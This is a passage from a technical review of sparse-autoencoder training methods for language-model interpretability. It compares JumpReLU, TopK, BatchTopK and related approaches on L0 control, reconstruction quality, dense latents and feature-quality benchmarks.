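JumpReLU's other main settings are the bandwidth and the starting threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues set both to 0.001 and report that these defaults transfer quite reliably to other models, layers and sites if the activations are rescaled first. They do not make the same claim for the relationship between λ and L0.

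Some users have had more trouble. One experienced user needed about 2 billion tokens to train an SAE with the original recipe. For roughly the first billion tokens, L0 barely fell and raising λ seemed to have no effect. The same user never got the recipe to work on small synthetic problems.

The two accounts are compatible for language models, because Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained for 8 billion tokens and compared SAEs only after they had converged. Someone who stops much earlier, or checks progress after a few hundred million tokens, may see only the slow start.

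The start is slow because Adam, the usual optimizer, rescales gradients so that a parameter moves, on average, by no more than about the learning rate per step. The learning rate is 0.00007, and the parameter is the logarithm of the threshold. With λ = 0.001, the threshold of an isolated latent should settle near √0.001, or 0.032, which is 32 times its starting value, so its logarithm has to rise by about 3.5. By a rough calculation, this takes at least 50,000 steps, or 200 million tokens, even if every step goes in the right direction. Real thresholds take longer because few tokens fall in the window and their gradients often have opposite signs.

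Bussmann and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0003, about four times higher, and tuned their JumpReLU SAEs with runs of a billion tokens. This fits the explanation, although their setup differed in other ways too.

### Anthropic's recipe

In January 2025, Anthropic's interpretability team published a different way to train JumpReLU SAEs. Its loss has three parts:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum over latents of tanh(4 f_i ‖d_i‖)) + λ_P × (sum over latents of max(θ_i − f_i, 0) ‖d_i‖)

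The second part replaces the count of active latents with a smooth approximation. The quantity f_i ‖d_i‖ is the length of latent i's contribution to the reconstruction. The tanh function is zero at zero, rises steeply, then levels off toward 1.

| Length of contribution | Count | tanh penalty | Slope of the tanh penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.38 | 3.4 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.76 | 1.7 |
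| 0.5 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.005 |

For a strong latent, the penalty is almost exactly 1 and its slope is almost zero, so it causes very little shrinkage. For a weak latent, the penalty is below 1 and falls further if the latent shrinks, much as under L1. The penalty is close to a count of active latents at the start of training, when the thresholds are about 1.1 and the decoder directions have a length of about 0.58. Even a barely active latent then contributes about 0.64 (1.1 × 0.58) and has a penalty of 0.99. If training later makes the thresholds or decoder directions much smaller, the penalty will resemble a count less closely.

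The tanh penalty depends on the latents' values, so its gradient reaches the encoder and decoder as well as the thresholds, whereas the original L0 penalty's gradient reaches only the thresholds.

The third part of the loss, which Anthropic's team calls the pre-act loss, penalizes latents that are off. A latent that is off on nearly every token is penalized just as often, so training gradually lowers its threshold. The weight λ_P is only 0.000003, because most latents are off on any given token and the penalties add up. The team found this term extremely helpful in reducing dead latents. AuxK serves the same purpose in TopK SAEs.

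The starting biases also help prevent dead latents. Anthropic's team runs part of the data through the untrained encoder and sets each latent's bias so that about 10,000 latents are active on each token. In a dictionary of a million latents, each one then starts active on about 1% of tokens, compared with nearly half under the original recipe.

Finally, λ rises linearly from zero to its final value, usually between 10 and 20, over all of training, not just the first 10,000 steps as in the original recipe. The pressure towards sparsity therefore keeps growing until the last step, so an SAE's L0 halfway through training is a poor guide to its final L0.

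Anthropic's team did not test most of these changes separately and presented the recipe as a starting point for other groups. The user who had struggled with the original recipe found this one much easier. L0 responded to λ as it does in an L1 SAE, training needed fewer tokens, and the method worked on synthetic data. Reaching a particular L0 still takes a sweep, but each run is shorter and more informative.

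### The two bandwidths on a common scale

For Gemma 2 2B, Anthropic's bandwidth of 2 gives a window roughly 40 times wider than the original bandwidth of 0.001. The raw ratio is 2,000, but the two teams scale their activations differently. Rajamanoharan and colleagues make the average squared length 1, whereas Anthropic's team makes the average length √n, where n is the number of coordinates. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 coordinates, and √2304 is 48, so a bandwidth of 2 on Anthropic's scale corresponds to 2/48, or about 0.042, on the original scale.

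The factor is 2,000/√n, where n is the number of coordinates, so it is about 72 for a model with 768 coordinates and 28 for one with 5,120. It is only a rough guide, because Anthropic's decoder directions don't have a fixed length. When the directions have their starting length of 0.58, a change of 2 in a latent's value changes its contribution by about 1.2. The window would then be about 24 times wider, instead of 40, if measured by contributions.

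Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose a similarly wide bandwidth of 1 for their synthetic data. Their activations have an average length of 28, so this corresponds to about 0.036 for activations scaled to an average length of 1, or 36 times the original bandwidth. With their retuned settings, JumpReLU SAEs trained well and had few dead latents.

A wider window makes the threshold updates less noisy. In the earlier example, a latent active on 1% of tokens had a value in the window about once in five batches. Anthropic's batches are eight times as large, at 32,768 tokens. With that batch size and a window 40 times wider, the same latent would have about 65 values in the window per batch. This is probably a large part of why the recipe is easier to train, although the other changes may matter too.

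A wider window probably adds the bias described earlier, which led Lieberum and colleagues to prefer a narrow one. They trained on at least 4 billion tokens, so the noisier updates from a narrow window had plenty of time to average out. Someone training on fewer tokens may do better with a wider window.

### Aiming JumpReLU at a chosen L0

A researcher can also avoid the sweep by putting the wanted L0 into the loss. Rajamanoharan and colleagues replace the usual penalty with a squared one, where T is the target:

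loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (L0/T − 1)²

One more active latent changes the penalty by about

2λ (L0/T − 1)/T.

This is the effective penalty for each additional active latent, and it acts as λ does in the ordinary loss. It is positive when L0 is above the target, which pushes thresholds up, and negative when L0 is below the target, so activating more latents lowers the loss.

The penalty for each additional active latent is zero exactly at the target, so the SAE normally settles slightly above it. Suppose an ordinary JumpReLU SAE would need a penalty of 0.001 per active latent to end up with about 50 active latents. With λ = 1 and T = 50, the penalty for an additional latent is 0.008 at an L0 of 60 and falls to 0.001 at 51.25, so the SAE would settle about 2.5% above its target. A larger λ would reduce this gap.

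Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried this with λ = 1 on one layer of Gemma 2 9B. The trained SAEs had L0 close to their targets and reconstructed about as well as ordinary JumpReLU SAEs with the same L0. λ now controls how closely training keeps L0 to the target, so one value can work for many targets.

A penalty on each token's count of active latents behaves differently from a penalty on the average count over a batch. Suppose that T = 50 and a batch has two tokens, one with 20 active latents and the other with 80. The average is 50, so a penalty on the average is zero, but a penalty on each token's count is 0.36λ for both tokens. Penalizing each token's count pushes every token towards the same number of active latents, which would remove one of JumpReLU's advantages over TopK.

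### Adjusting λ during training

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso keep the ordinary penalty and let a feedback controller change λ as training proceeds. The controller multiplies λ by a factor m, which it updates after every batch in four steps:

1. Update a running average of L0, in which the newest batch has a weight of 1%.
2. Compute the relative error e, which is the distance between this average and the target, divided by the target.
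3. Compute the step size Δ = 0.0003 × g × tanh(10e). The factor g is normally 1, but 0.01 if L0 is already moving towards the target.
4. Multiply m by 1 + Δ if L0 is too high, or by 1 − Δ if it is too low.

For example, if the target is 25 and the running average is 30, then e = 0.2 and tanh(2) is about 0.96. If L0 is not falling, Δ is about 0.00029, and m would double in about 2,400 batches, a little over 1% of a training run in their experiments. Once L0 starts to fall, the step shrinks to a hundredth of that size and m hardly changes. Without this reduction, the controller would keep raising λ while earlier increases were still taking effect, and L0 would overshoot the target.

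The squared penalty pushes on L0 only when L0 differs from the target, whereas the controller can hold λ at whatever value keeps L0 on target. The controller also applies the same penalty coefficient to every token and works for L1 SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used it to train L1 and JumpReLU SAEs at L0 values from 15 to 45, so they could compare them with BatchTopK at equal sparsity.

The controller has several constants to set, and the published test covers only synthetic data. But m can vary 10,000-fold, from 0.01 to 100, far more than the 25-fold range of coefficients that Bussmann and colleagues needed for their two models. The controller and the squared penalty both remove the sweep over λ, but they don't help when the bandwidth is too narrow for the thresholds to learn, because they can influence L0 only through the same gradients.

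### When noise pushes L0 off target

A sparsity target in the loss gives less control than a fixed k, because training can miss the target. Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, give an extreme example. They studied SAEs that add random noise to each latent's pre-activation before deciding which latents are active, and hoped the noise would encourage latents for more general concepts. They trained the SAEs on a small one-layer language model, with 2,048 latents and a target of 256 active ones, and used the squared penalty for JumpReLU.

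| Starting noise level | JumpReLU L0 | TopK L0 | Variance explained, JumpReLU | Variance explained, TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 270 | 256 | 92% | 90% |
| 0.05 | 270 | 256 | 78% | 75% |
| 0.14 | 268 | 256 | 71% | 61% |
| 0.22 | 331 | 256 | 63% | 47% |
| 0.37 | 203 | 256 | 47% | 35% |
| 0.61 | 122 | 256 | 34% | 25% |

Without noise, JumpReLU's L0 ended 5% above its target, as expected from a squared penalty. Moderate noise raised L0 to 331, and stronger noise lowered it to 203 and then 122. Baker and Li attribute the low values to noise pushing pre-activations below their thresholds faster than the penalty could lower the thresholds during training. TopK kept exactly 256 latents per token and BatchTopK kept an average of 256, because their selection rules fix these numbers.

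TopK's steady count did not make it more robust in other ways. At the highest noise level, Baker and Li ran the same token through the SAE twice and compared the two sets of active latents. Of the latents active in either run, 7.5% were active in both, barely more than the 6.7% expected by chance. For JumpReLU the figure was 26%. TopK also explained less of the variance at every noise level, even where JumpReLU had less than half as many active latents. Ordinary SAE training has no injected noise, so JumpReLU's 5% error is a better guide to it than the misses of up to 52%. Still, the experiment shows that researchers should measure the final L0 of a JumpReLU SAE even when they have set a target.

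### What recent public collections use

Training SAEs for every layer of a large model is expensive, so many researchers use collections that others have released. These collections differ in the method used to train them.

| Collection | Language models | Method | How L0 was set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2 | JumpReLU | sweep over λ |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3 | JumpReLU | squared penalty, targets from 10 to 150 |
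| Qwen-Scope (2026) | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | TopK | k = 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE (2026) | Qwen3, instruction-tuned | JumpReLU | target of 80 or 160 |

Lieberum and colleagues chose JumpReLU for Gemma Scope because it had reconstructed slightly better than the alternatives in earlier tests, and because it lets the number of active latents vary between tokens. The second reason also applies to BatchTopK, which appeared a few months later.

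Google DeepMind (2025) announced Gemma Scope 2 on 19 December. In the technical paper, McDougall and colleagues again cite JumpReLU's slight advantage in reconstruction, but they replace the ordinary L0 penalty with a squared one to aim for particular sparsity levels. They divide the squared gap between L0 and its target by the target, so that the penalty pushes on L0 about as strongly as the ordinary one does. They also raise λ over 50,000 steps instead of 10,000.

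Another reason for their choice was that JumpReLU allows a direct penalty on latents that are active too often. The stand-in derivatives that estimate L0 also estimate how often each latent is active, so the loss can penalize the most frequent ones. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, this penalty prevented high-frequency latents from forming.

The L0 target can also change during training. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues used single-layer SAEs to build SAE-like models that span several layers. These models started with too many active latents, and forcing L0 down at once could have made training unstable, so the researchers set the target high at first and lowered it over 50,000 steps. The same schedule is easy to apply to k in a TopK SAE.

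*Qwen-Scope* describes its TopK training without comparing it to other methods. In the same year, another group at Alibaba chose JumpReLU for three instruction-tuned Qwen3 models in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The group chose it for much the same reasons as those given for the first Gemma Scope, and because that collection had produced strong results in practice. They did not compare JumpReLU with TopK themselves, so the two Qwen collections are not evidence that either method suits these models better.

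He and colleagues show that JumpReLU can need very little tuning once the loss includes a target L0. They used λ = 1 and a bandwidth of 0.001 for every SAE, across layers, dictionary sizes and three sites within each layer. Most of the SAEs on the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, reconstructed its activations reasonably well. The clear exception was the attention output of layer 2, where SAEs with 65,000 latents explained relatively little of the variance at both targets. He and colleagues suspect that the larger dictionary was harder to optimize at that site. They plot their results against the target L0 instead of the measured L0, so any SAEs that missed their targets would appear at the wrong sparsity.

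## Reconstruction quality at equal sparsity

At the same L0, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs reconstruct activations almost equally well, and all three clearly beat SAEs trained with an L1 penalty. The ranking of the three varies between experiments, and the gaps are small enough that modest differences in L0 or training length can produce them.

### Matching the conditions

A fair comparison trains every SAE on activations from the same layer of the same language model, with the same number of latents and the same L0. Training length also matters because the methods learn at different speeds, and JumpReLU's thresholds may still be rising if a run ends early.

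Results from different papers rarely meet these conditions, so only comparisons within a paper are reliable. For example, Gao and colleagues fed their language models passages of 64 tokens, Bussmann and colleagues used up to 128, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested on passages of 1,024.

L0 is the hardest condition to match because only TopK and BatchTopK let researchers set it directly. For the other methods, Gao and colleagues estimated the error at a common L0 by drawing straight lines between neighboring runs on logarithmic axes. For example, if one L1 SAE has an L0 of 100 and an error of 0.20, and another has an L0 of 160 and an error of 0.16, the estimated error at an L0 of 128 is about 0.178. This method works if the true curve is smooth and neither run was unusually good or bad.

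Rajamanoharan and colleagues avoided the problem in their main results by comparing whole curves, and matched L0 only loosely for their human ratings.

A mismatch in L0 matters less when one method has a large lead in reconstruction error. In Gao and colleagues' scaling law for GPT-4, an autoencoder with 131,072 latents has about 3% lower error when 20% more latents are active. A 3% lead therefore means little if L0 differs by 20%, but a 30% lead would remain after correcting for that difference. Because a small gap in error can correspond to a larger gap in L0, it helps to know both how much lower the error is at the same L0 and how many fewer active latents give the same error.

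### The 2024 comparisons

Gao and colleagues compared TopK with ReLU, ProLU and Gated SAEs. With 32,768 latents, TopK had a lower squared error than ReLU and ProLU at the same L0 and was about level with Gated. Its lead over ReLU grew with dictionary size. They also inserted SAEs with 131,072 latents at layer 8 of GPT-2 small and measured the effect on next-token prediction. TopK did better than every other activation function, by a larger margin than in squared error.

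Anthropic's interpretability team repeated part of this work in June 2024 and presented the results informally. TopK and Gated SAEs performed about equally, and both had a much better tradeoff between L0 and squared error than ordinary L1 SAEs. The team had tuned the two newer methods less and had not used AuxK, so the comparison, if anything, favored L1.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues then compared JumpReLU with TopK and Gated SAEs on Gemma 2 9B. They trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on the MLP and attention outputs of layers 9, 20 and 31, and on the residual stream after each of those layers. Their main measure was delta LM loss over about two million tokens. At a given L0, JumpReLU consistently did better than Gated, and it did as well as TopK or slightly better. They call JumpReLU a mild improvement overall. They published results for only one language model, but report that early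 experiments on the Pythia models gave very similar results.

Bussmann and colleagues compared BatchTopK with TopK on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, using 12,288 latents, and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using 16,384, at L0 values of 16, 32 and 64. BatchTopK had lower squared error and delta LM loss on both models. When they varied the dictionary size on GPT-2 small, BatchTopK still did better in most cases.

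The comparison with JumpReLU depended on the model. On GPT-2 small, BatchTopK had lower squared error and lower delta LM loss at every L0. On Gemma 2 2B, its squared error was again lower at every L0, but its delta LM loss was lower only at an L0 of 16. These JumpReLU SAEs trained on one billion tokens, an eighth as many as Rajamanoharan and colleagues used, so thresholds that had not yet converged could explain part of BatchTopK's lead. However, the higher learning rate should have helped the thresholds converge sooner.

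### Why squared error and prediction loss can disagree

Squared error weights errors in all directions equally, but a language model's later layers respond strongly to errors in some directions and barely to errors in others. Suppose an error of length u in one direction raises the prediction loss by 0.01u², and an error of length v in another raises it by 0.5v². An SAE that leaves errors of u = 3 and v = 1 has a squared error of 10 and raises the loss by 0.59. One that leaves u = 4 and v = 0 has a squared error of 16 but raises the loss by only 0.16.

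Average squared error depends mostly on tokens with large activations, whereas delta LM loss weights every token's prediction equally. BatchTopK gives more latents to tokens with large activations, which should improve its squared error more than its delta LM loss. This may be why its results on Gemma 2 2B were mixed, but Bussmann and colleagues did not test this.

For a single method, squared error is a good guide to prediction loss. When Gao and colleagues fixed L0 and changed only the dictionary size, a clean power law related the two, but the relationship was different for each activation function. At an L0 of 128 and the same squared error, TopK SAEs had a lower prediction loss than the others. Comparing methods therefore requires both measures.

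### How large the gaps are

A method from 2026 gives a way to measure the gaps, because it converts existing SAEs while holding their L0 nearly constant. Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, replace the fixed activation function with a trainable one, a ratio of two polynomials:

r(t) = (a₀ + a₁t + … + a₉t⁹) / (1 + |b₁||t| + … + |b₈||t|⁸)

Here t is a rescaled pre-activation, and a ReLU removes any negative output. The denominator is at least 1, so the function stays finite. All latents share the same function, which adds only 20 numbers to the SAE, including two scale factors.

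Yin and colleagues start from a published SAE and copy its weights. They set the new function to imitate the old one, then fine-tune everything on about 20 million tokens, with a penalty that keeps L0 near its original value. As a control, they repeat the fine-tuning with the function frozen. These are the squared errors (multiplied by 100) for SAEs with 4,096 latents on layer 8 of Pythia-160m.

| Original SAE | Original L0 | Original error | Fine-tuned, function frozen | Fine-tuned, function trained | Delta LM loss, original and trained |
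|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 122 | 2.60 | 2.54 | 1.69 | 0.404, 0.187 |
| JumpReLU | 155 | 1.34 | 1.33 | 1.31 | 0.116, 0.116 |
| TopK | 160 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 1.24 | 0.125, 0.105 |

The original ReLU SAE has about twice the error of the original JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, partly because it has fewer active latents. The JumpReLU and TopK SAEs differ by 3% in both error and L0. Error falls steeply as L0 rises in this setting, and a TopK SAE with 640 active latents has an error of only 0.15, so the difference in L0 could explain the whole gap between JumpReLU and TopK. JumpReLU has a lower delta LM loss than TopK despite its higher squared error. Bussmann and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement between the two metrics on Gemma 2 2B.

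In the same experiments, at an L0 of about 40, training the function lowered the error of the L1-trained ReLU SAE by 25% and closed about 80% of its gap to TopK. This implies that TopK's error was about 31% below the original ReLU SAE's. In one case, the converted SAE matched the ReLU SAE's error with about half as many active latents. TopK still had lower error than the converted SAEs at L0 values of 40 and 80, so it probably reduces the number of active latents needed by at least as much.

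The three newer methods differ much less from each other than from L1. In Stępień and colleagues' comparison on Gemma 2 2B, described earlier, BatchTopK explained the same share of the variance as TopK with 4% fewer active latents. In these experiments, any of the three needs roughly half as many active latents as L1, with differences of a few percent among them.

The trained function also suggests that the ReLU SAE lacked a sharp cut-off near zero. The function began as an exact ReLU and developed a smooth but steep jump there, which resembles JumpReLU's threshold. Fine-tuning with the function frozen produced only 7% of the reduction in error, so further training of the weights was not the main cause. JumpReLU and TopK, which already have a sharp cut-off, gained much less.

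Those smaller gains were fairly consistent. Of 51 SAEs on Pythia-160m, conversion lowered the squared error of 47, left three unchanged and raised one slightly. For TopK SAEs with 4,096 latents, the reduction grew from 0.6% at an L0 of 20 to 13.3% at an L0 of 640, where little error was left to remove. However, the error of a TopK SAE on GPT-2 small fell by 9.3% at an L0 of only 32. On Gemma 2 2B, the error fell for 27 of the 36 JumpReLU and TopK SAEs.

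Yin and colleagues also prove that a rational function can always match ReLU at the same L0. Under further assumptions about the data, it can also beat JumpReLU and, for large enough k, TopK. They did not study whether the converted latents are easier to understand. For one pair of SAEs, classifiers using all the latents reached the same accuracy across eight tasks, 93.7%, so conversion at least did not remove information those tasks needed.

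### More dense latents

The newer methods tend to produce a larger number of dense latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens. Rajamanoharan and colleagues counted these over about 10 million tokens in their residual-stream SAEs on Gemma 2 9B. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs had more dense latents than Gated SAEs with similar delta LM loss, and JumpReLU SAEs had no more than TopK SAEs. When the cut-off was lowered to 1% of tokens, Gated SAEs had about as many latents above it as JumpReLU SAEs, and considerably more at high L0.

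Dense latents made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary in every case, or fewer than 79 of 131,072. They can still account for a noticeable part of L0, because the average L0 is the fraction of tokens on which each latent is active, summed over all latents. If an SAE had 78 dense latents, each active on at least 10% of tokens, they would add at least 7.8 to the average L0.

Anthropic's team used lower cut-offs in its June 2024 comparison, counting the latents active on more than 1% and more than 0.1% of tokens.

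| SAE | L0 | Latents active on more than 1% of tokens | Latents active on more than 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 50 | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
| TopK, k = 20 | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| ReLU with L1 | 38 | 13 | 360 |

A higher L0 raises these counts, so the k = 50 row is not directly comparable with the others. But the TopK SAE with k = 20 has about half the L0 of the L1 SAE and still has four times as many latents above 1%. The Gated SAE has even fewer above 1% than the L1 SAE, but many more between 0.1% and 1%.

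The team found dense latents mostly harmful at high k. With k = 100, dozens of latents were active on more than 10% of tokens, and most made no apparent sense. Some high-k runs had several latents active on 20% to 50% of tokens, also without a clear explanation. The team also examined the densest latents of an SAE with k = 20 and 256,000 latents, trained on an 18-layer model, and did not consider them a problem. Rajamanoharan and colleagues likewise found that dense JumpReLU latents tended to be harder to interpret, but less so in sparser SAEs.

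One possible reason is that a high k gives many tokens more active latents than they need, and training uses the extra ones for directions that lower the error slightly on almost every token. Anthropic's team recommends a lower L0, which the newer methods make practical because they need fewer active latents for the same error.

Another option is to penalize dense latents directly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues expected this to be possible with JumpReLU, but warned that the penalty might move JumpReLU's reconstruction–sparsity curve back towards that of Gated SAEs. If it does, part of JumpReLU's lead over Gated SAEs comes from dense latents, and the penalty that McDougall and colleagues used to prevent such latents in Gemma Scope 2 also made reconstruction somewhat less accurate at a given L0.

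### Ratings of interpretability

Better reconstruction would be of little use if the latents became harder to understand. Rajamanoharan and colleagues asked five people to judge latents from 81 SAEs spanning three methods, three layers, three sites and three sparsity levels. Without knowing which method had produced each latent, the raters read text that activated it to different degrees and answered yes, maybe or no to whether the latent mostly tracked one concept. TopK, JumpReLU and Gated latents received similar ratings.

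The study collected 405 ratings, 135 for each method. If about half of a method's latents were rated yes, the uncertainty from sampling alone would be about eight percentage points either way. The study could therefore have detected only a large loss of interpretability.

The automated test was much larger, with 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs. Gemini Flash, a Google language model, wrote an explanation of each latent from examples and then used it to predict the latent's activation on each token. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. JumpReLU SAEs scored slightly higher on average than Gated SAEs, but scores varied far more within each method than between methods. An untrained JumpReLU SAE scored much lower, but clearly above zero. Gemini Flash made its predictions on the same passages it had used to write the explanations, so the scores do not show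 how well the explanations would work on new text.

Anthropic's team also compared the newer methods with L1 SAEs. They scored 100 latents from 1 to 5 for how consistently each activated and how complex a concept it tracked, without knowing which SAE it came from. They saw no difference between methods. But they had hidden the weakest activations, which would have revealed which latents came from TopK or Gated SAEs, so the scores don't reflect one of the most visible differences.

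The team also automatically scored 200 to 250 latents from each of four SAEs. A TopK SAE with k = 20 and a Gated SAE scored as well as an L1 SAE with a lower L0 and a much higher squared error. The team cautions that the newer SAEs may be easier to predict simply because they have fewer weak activations.

Gao and colleagues tested activations of all strengths with a method that needs less compute and describes each latent by short token patterns. It finds the shortest run of tokens that still activates the latent, then checks which tokens can be replaced with wildcards. At the same dictionary size and a similar L0, the patterns for TopK latents predicted a share of the actual activations more than 1.5 times that for ReLU latents, though their predictions were correct slightly less often. This suggests that TopK latents have fewer stray activations outside their main pattern, although token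 patterns can describe only simple concepts.

Overall, the ratings provide no evidence that the newer methods improve reconstruction by making latents harder to understand, except for the dense latents at high L0.

### Better curves and practical tasks

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs that reconstruct better are also better for other uses. They trained over 200 SAEs of seven types on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, with dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. They scored the SAEs on eight measures.

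| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | how well the language model predicts text from the reconstruction |
| Automated interpretability | whether a language model's explanation predicts which passages activate a latent |
| Sparse probing | whether one or a few latents can identify a known concept |
| Feature absorption | whether a general latent fails on cases that a more specific latent covers |
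| Unlearning | whether suppressing latents removes dangerous biology knowledge but keeps other knowledge |
| Spurious correlation removal | whether removing latents stops a classifier from relying on an unwanted cue, such as gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation | whether removing one concept's latents leaves the detection of other concepts intact |
| RAVEL | whether changing latents alters one fact about an entity but not others |

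On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with 65,000 latents, BatchTopK had the best loss recovered at an L0 below 100. Next came TopK, JumpReLU and Gated, then Matryoshka and p-annealing SAEs, with ReLU last. (P-annealing gradually changes the L1 penalty into one closer to L0.) At an L0 between 100 and 500, most methods had nearly the same loss recovered, and only p-annealing and ReLU were clearly worse.

SAEs on the same layer rank in the same order by loss recovered as by delta LM loss, so the ranking from Karvonen and colleagues can be compared with the 2024 results. BatchTopK ranks ahead of JumpReLU at L0 values of 32 and 64, whereas Bussmann and colleagues found the opposite on the same layer. TopK also ranks ahead of JumpReLU, unlike in the results on Gemma 2 9B. Karvonen and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens, which may have been too few for JumpReLU. Across these studies, none of the three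 methods consistently ranks first.

The Matryoshka SAE is the clearest exception to the link between reconstruction and practical performance. The tested version is a BatchTopK SAE that also has to reconstruct each activation using only the first part of its dictionary, with that part set to several different lengths. This encourages the early latents to represent general concepts and the later ones to add detail. The Matryoshka SAE had lower loss recovered than TopK and BatchTopK but did best on five of the eight measures, especially at L0 values between 40 and 200. It led by about 30% to 40% on feature absorption and spurious correlation removal.

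ReLU SAEs had the worst loss recovered, but those with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200 were the best at identifying concepts with a single latent. They were also comparable to the others at unlearning. Gated SAEs reconstructed better than P-annealing SAEs but had more feature absorption.

Some of these measures separate SAEs poorly. The sparse-probing scores all fall within a narrow range, and the unlearning measure relies on one set of test questions because Gemma 2 2B did too badly on the rest. Matryoshka's advantage at removing spurious correlations also disappeared on Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents the tested concepts weakly. Matryoshka's large gains still show that changing what the dictionary has to learn can matter more than the differences of a few percent in reconstruction error between TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU.

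### Tests with known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared SAEs on synthetic data, where the true features are known. Their SynthSAEBench data contain 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together or form hierarchies, as "dog" and "animal" would. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than there are true features.

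They trained L1, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds at each level. The controller described earlier brought the L1 and JumpReLU SAEs to the target L0. They did not test plain TopK. They measured feature quality with two scores. The first is the average alignment between decoder directions and the true features matched to them. The second is the F1 score, which combines how many of a feature's occurrences a latent detects with how often the latent is right when it fires.

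JumpReLU and BatchTopK had nearly identical F1 scores at L0 values of 20 and 25, and were close on alignment and explained variance. Because the features were known, L0 was controlled and repeated runs averaged out noise, this is probably the best evidence that the choice between the two methods matters little, at least for data that fit the assumptions of SAEs.

Matryoshka SAEs again had the best features but poor reconstruction. Their F1 score peaked at about 0.88, while linear classifiers trained on the true labels reached 0.974. Every SAE therefore scored below the classifiers, even though each feature in these data is a direction.

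Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but poor features. They choose latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution and then picking the decoder direction that best matches the remainder. Some direction will always match the remainder a little by chance. By a rough calculation, the best of 4,096 random directions removes about 2% of a random remainder's squared length in 768 dimensions and about 5% in 256. So the error can fall at every step even when the chosen latent is unrelated to the features present.

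Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this by varying the number of dimensions from 1,536 down to 256, which makes the features overlap more. The other SAEs explained less of the variance as overlap increased. Matching Pursuit explained more, while its alignment and F1 scores fell. A reconstruction–sparsity curve would have ranked it first. (Such curves can also favor wrong features when L0 itself is too low, which a later section covers.)

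Surprisingly, L1 SAEs had the best alignment of all the methods when the strength of each feature varied widely from one occurrence to the next. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do not know why.

### An encoder that revises its answer

TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU share the same linear encoder and differ mainly in the cut-off they apply to its output, so their similar results are unsurprising. In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (October 2026), Vafaii, Rao and colleagues replaced the encoder itself. Their method, BeFOND, estimates the probability that each latent is on and revises these estimates several times for each activation.

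The revisions let overlapping latents compete. Suppose two latents have similar decoder directions and only the first one's feature is present. A linear encoder gives both a high pre-activation. In BeFOND, as the first latent accounts for more of the activation, less evidence remains for the second, and its probability falls. Vafaii and colleagues prove that when directions partly overlap, no encoder based on a single dot product per latent can in general compute the exact probability. The proof applies to JumpReLU and to BatchTopK with a fixed threshold, but not to TopK, where a latent's activity also depends on the other pre-activations.

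BeFOND also rescales the dictionary's updates so that rare features can learn about as fast as common ones. In ordinary training, a latent active on 0.1% of tokens receives, on average, a hundredth as much gradient as one active on 10%.

On SynthSAEBench, BeFOND recovered the true features better than BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs at every level of overlap tested. Choosing latents iteratively therefore does not always lead to the failure seen with Matching Pursuit.

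Vafaii and colleagues trained BeFOND and BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using 50 million tokens. They also tested the published Gemma Scope JumpReLU SAEs, which had been trained on 8 billion tokens. These are the RAVEL scores with 524,288 latents, the largest size tested.

| Method | Training tokens | RAVEL score |
|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 50 million | 0.827 |
| JumpReLU (Gemma Scope) | 8 billion | 0.756 |
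| BatchTopK | 50 million | 0.748 |

The score averages how often an intervention changes the intended fact and how well it preserves other facts. BeFOND beat BatchTopK on both. It was also the most accurate when a single latent had to identify a concept, at 78.9%, compared with 77.4% for the Matryoshka SAE and the Gemma Scope JumpReLU SAE. The differences were smaller with five latents.

These scores measure feature quality, not reconstruction at a matched L0. BeFOND also needs more computation because it updates its estimates ten times for each activation. The short training may have lowered BatchTopK's score, but the JumpReLU SAE, which had 160 times as much training data, scored only 0.008 higher, about a tenth of BeFOND's lead.

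## Using the trained autoencoder: fixed count or fixed threshold

On text like their training data, the three methods reconstruct almost equally well, but they use different rules to choose which latents are active for a new token. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs keep their training rules, so TopK activates exactly k latents for every token and JumpReLU can activate any number.

BatchTopK needs a new rule, because its training rule would make a token's code depend on the rest of the batch.

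### Converting BatchTopK to a threshold

Bussmann and colleagues run the trained SAE on several batches and record the smallest positive value that BatchTopK keeps in each. They average these values to get the threshold θ. From then on, the SAE uses JumpReLU with the same θ for every latent.

Suppose the smallest surviving values in three batches are 2.0, 1.6 and 1.8. The threshold is their average, 1.8, so a latent is now active when its pre-activation exceeds 1.8. A token with values 1.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 has no active latents. If its values double to 3.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, the first latent becomes active. TopK with k = 2 would keep the first two latents in both cases, because doubling all the values doesn't change their order.

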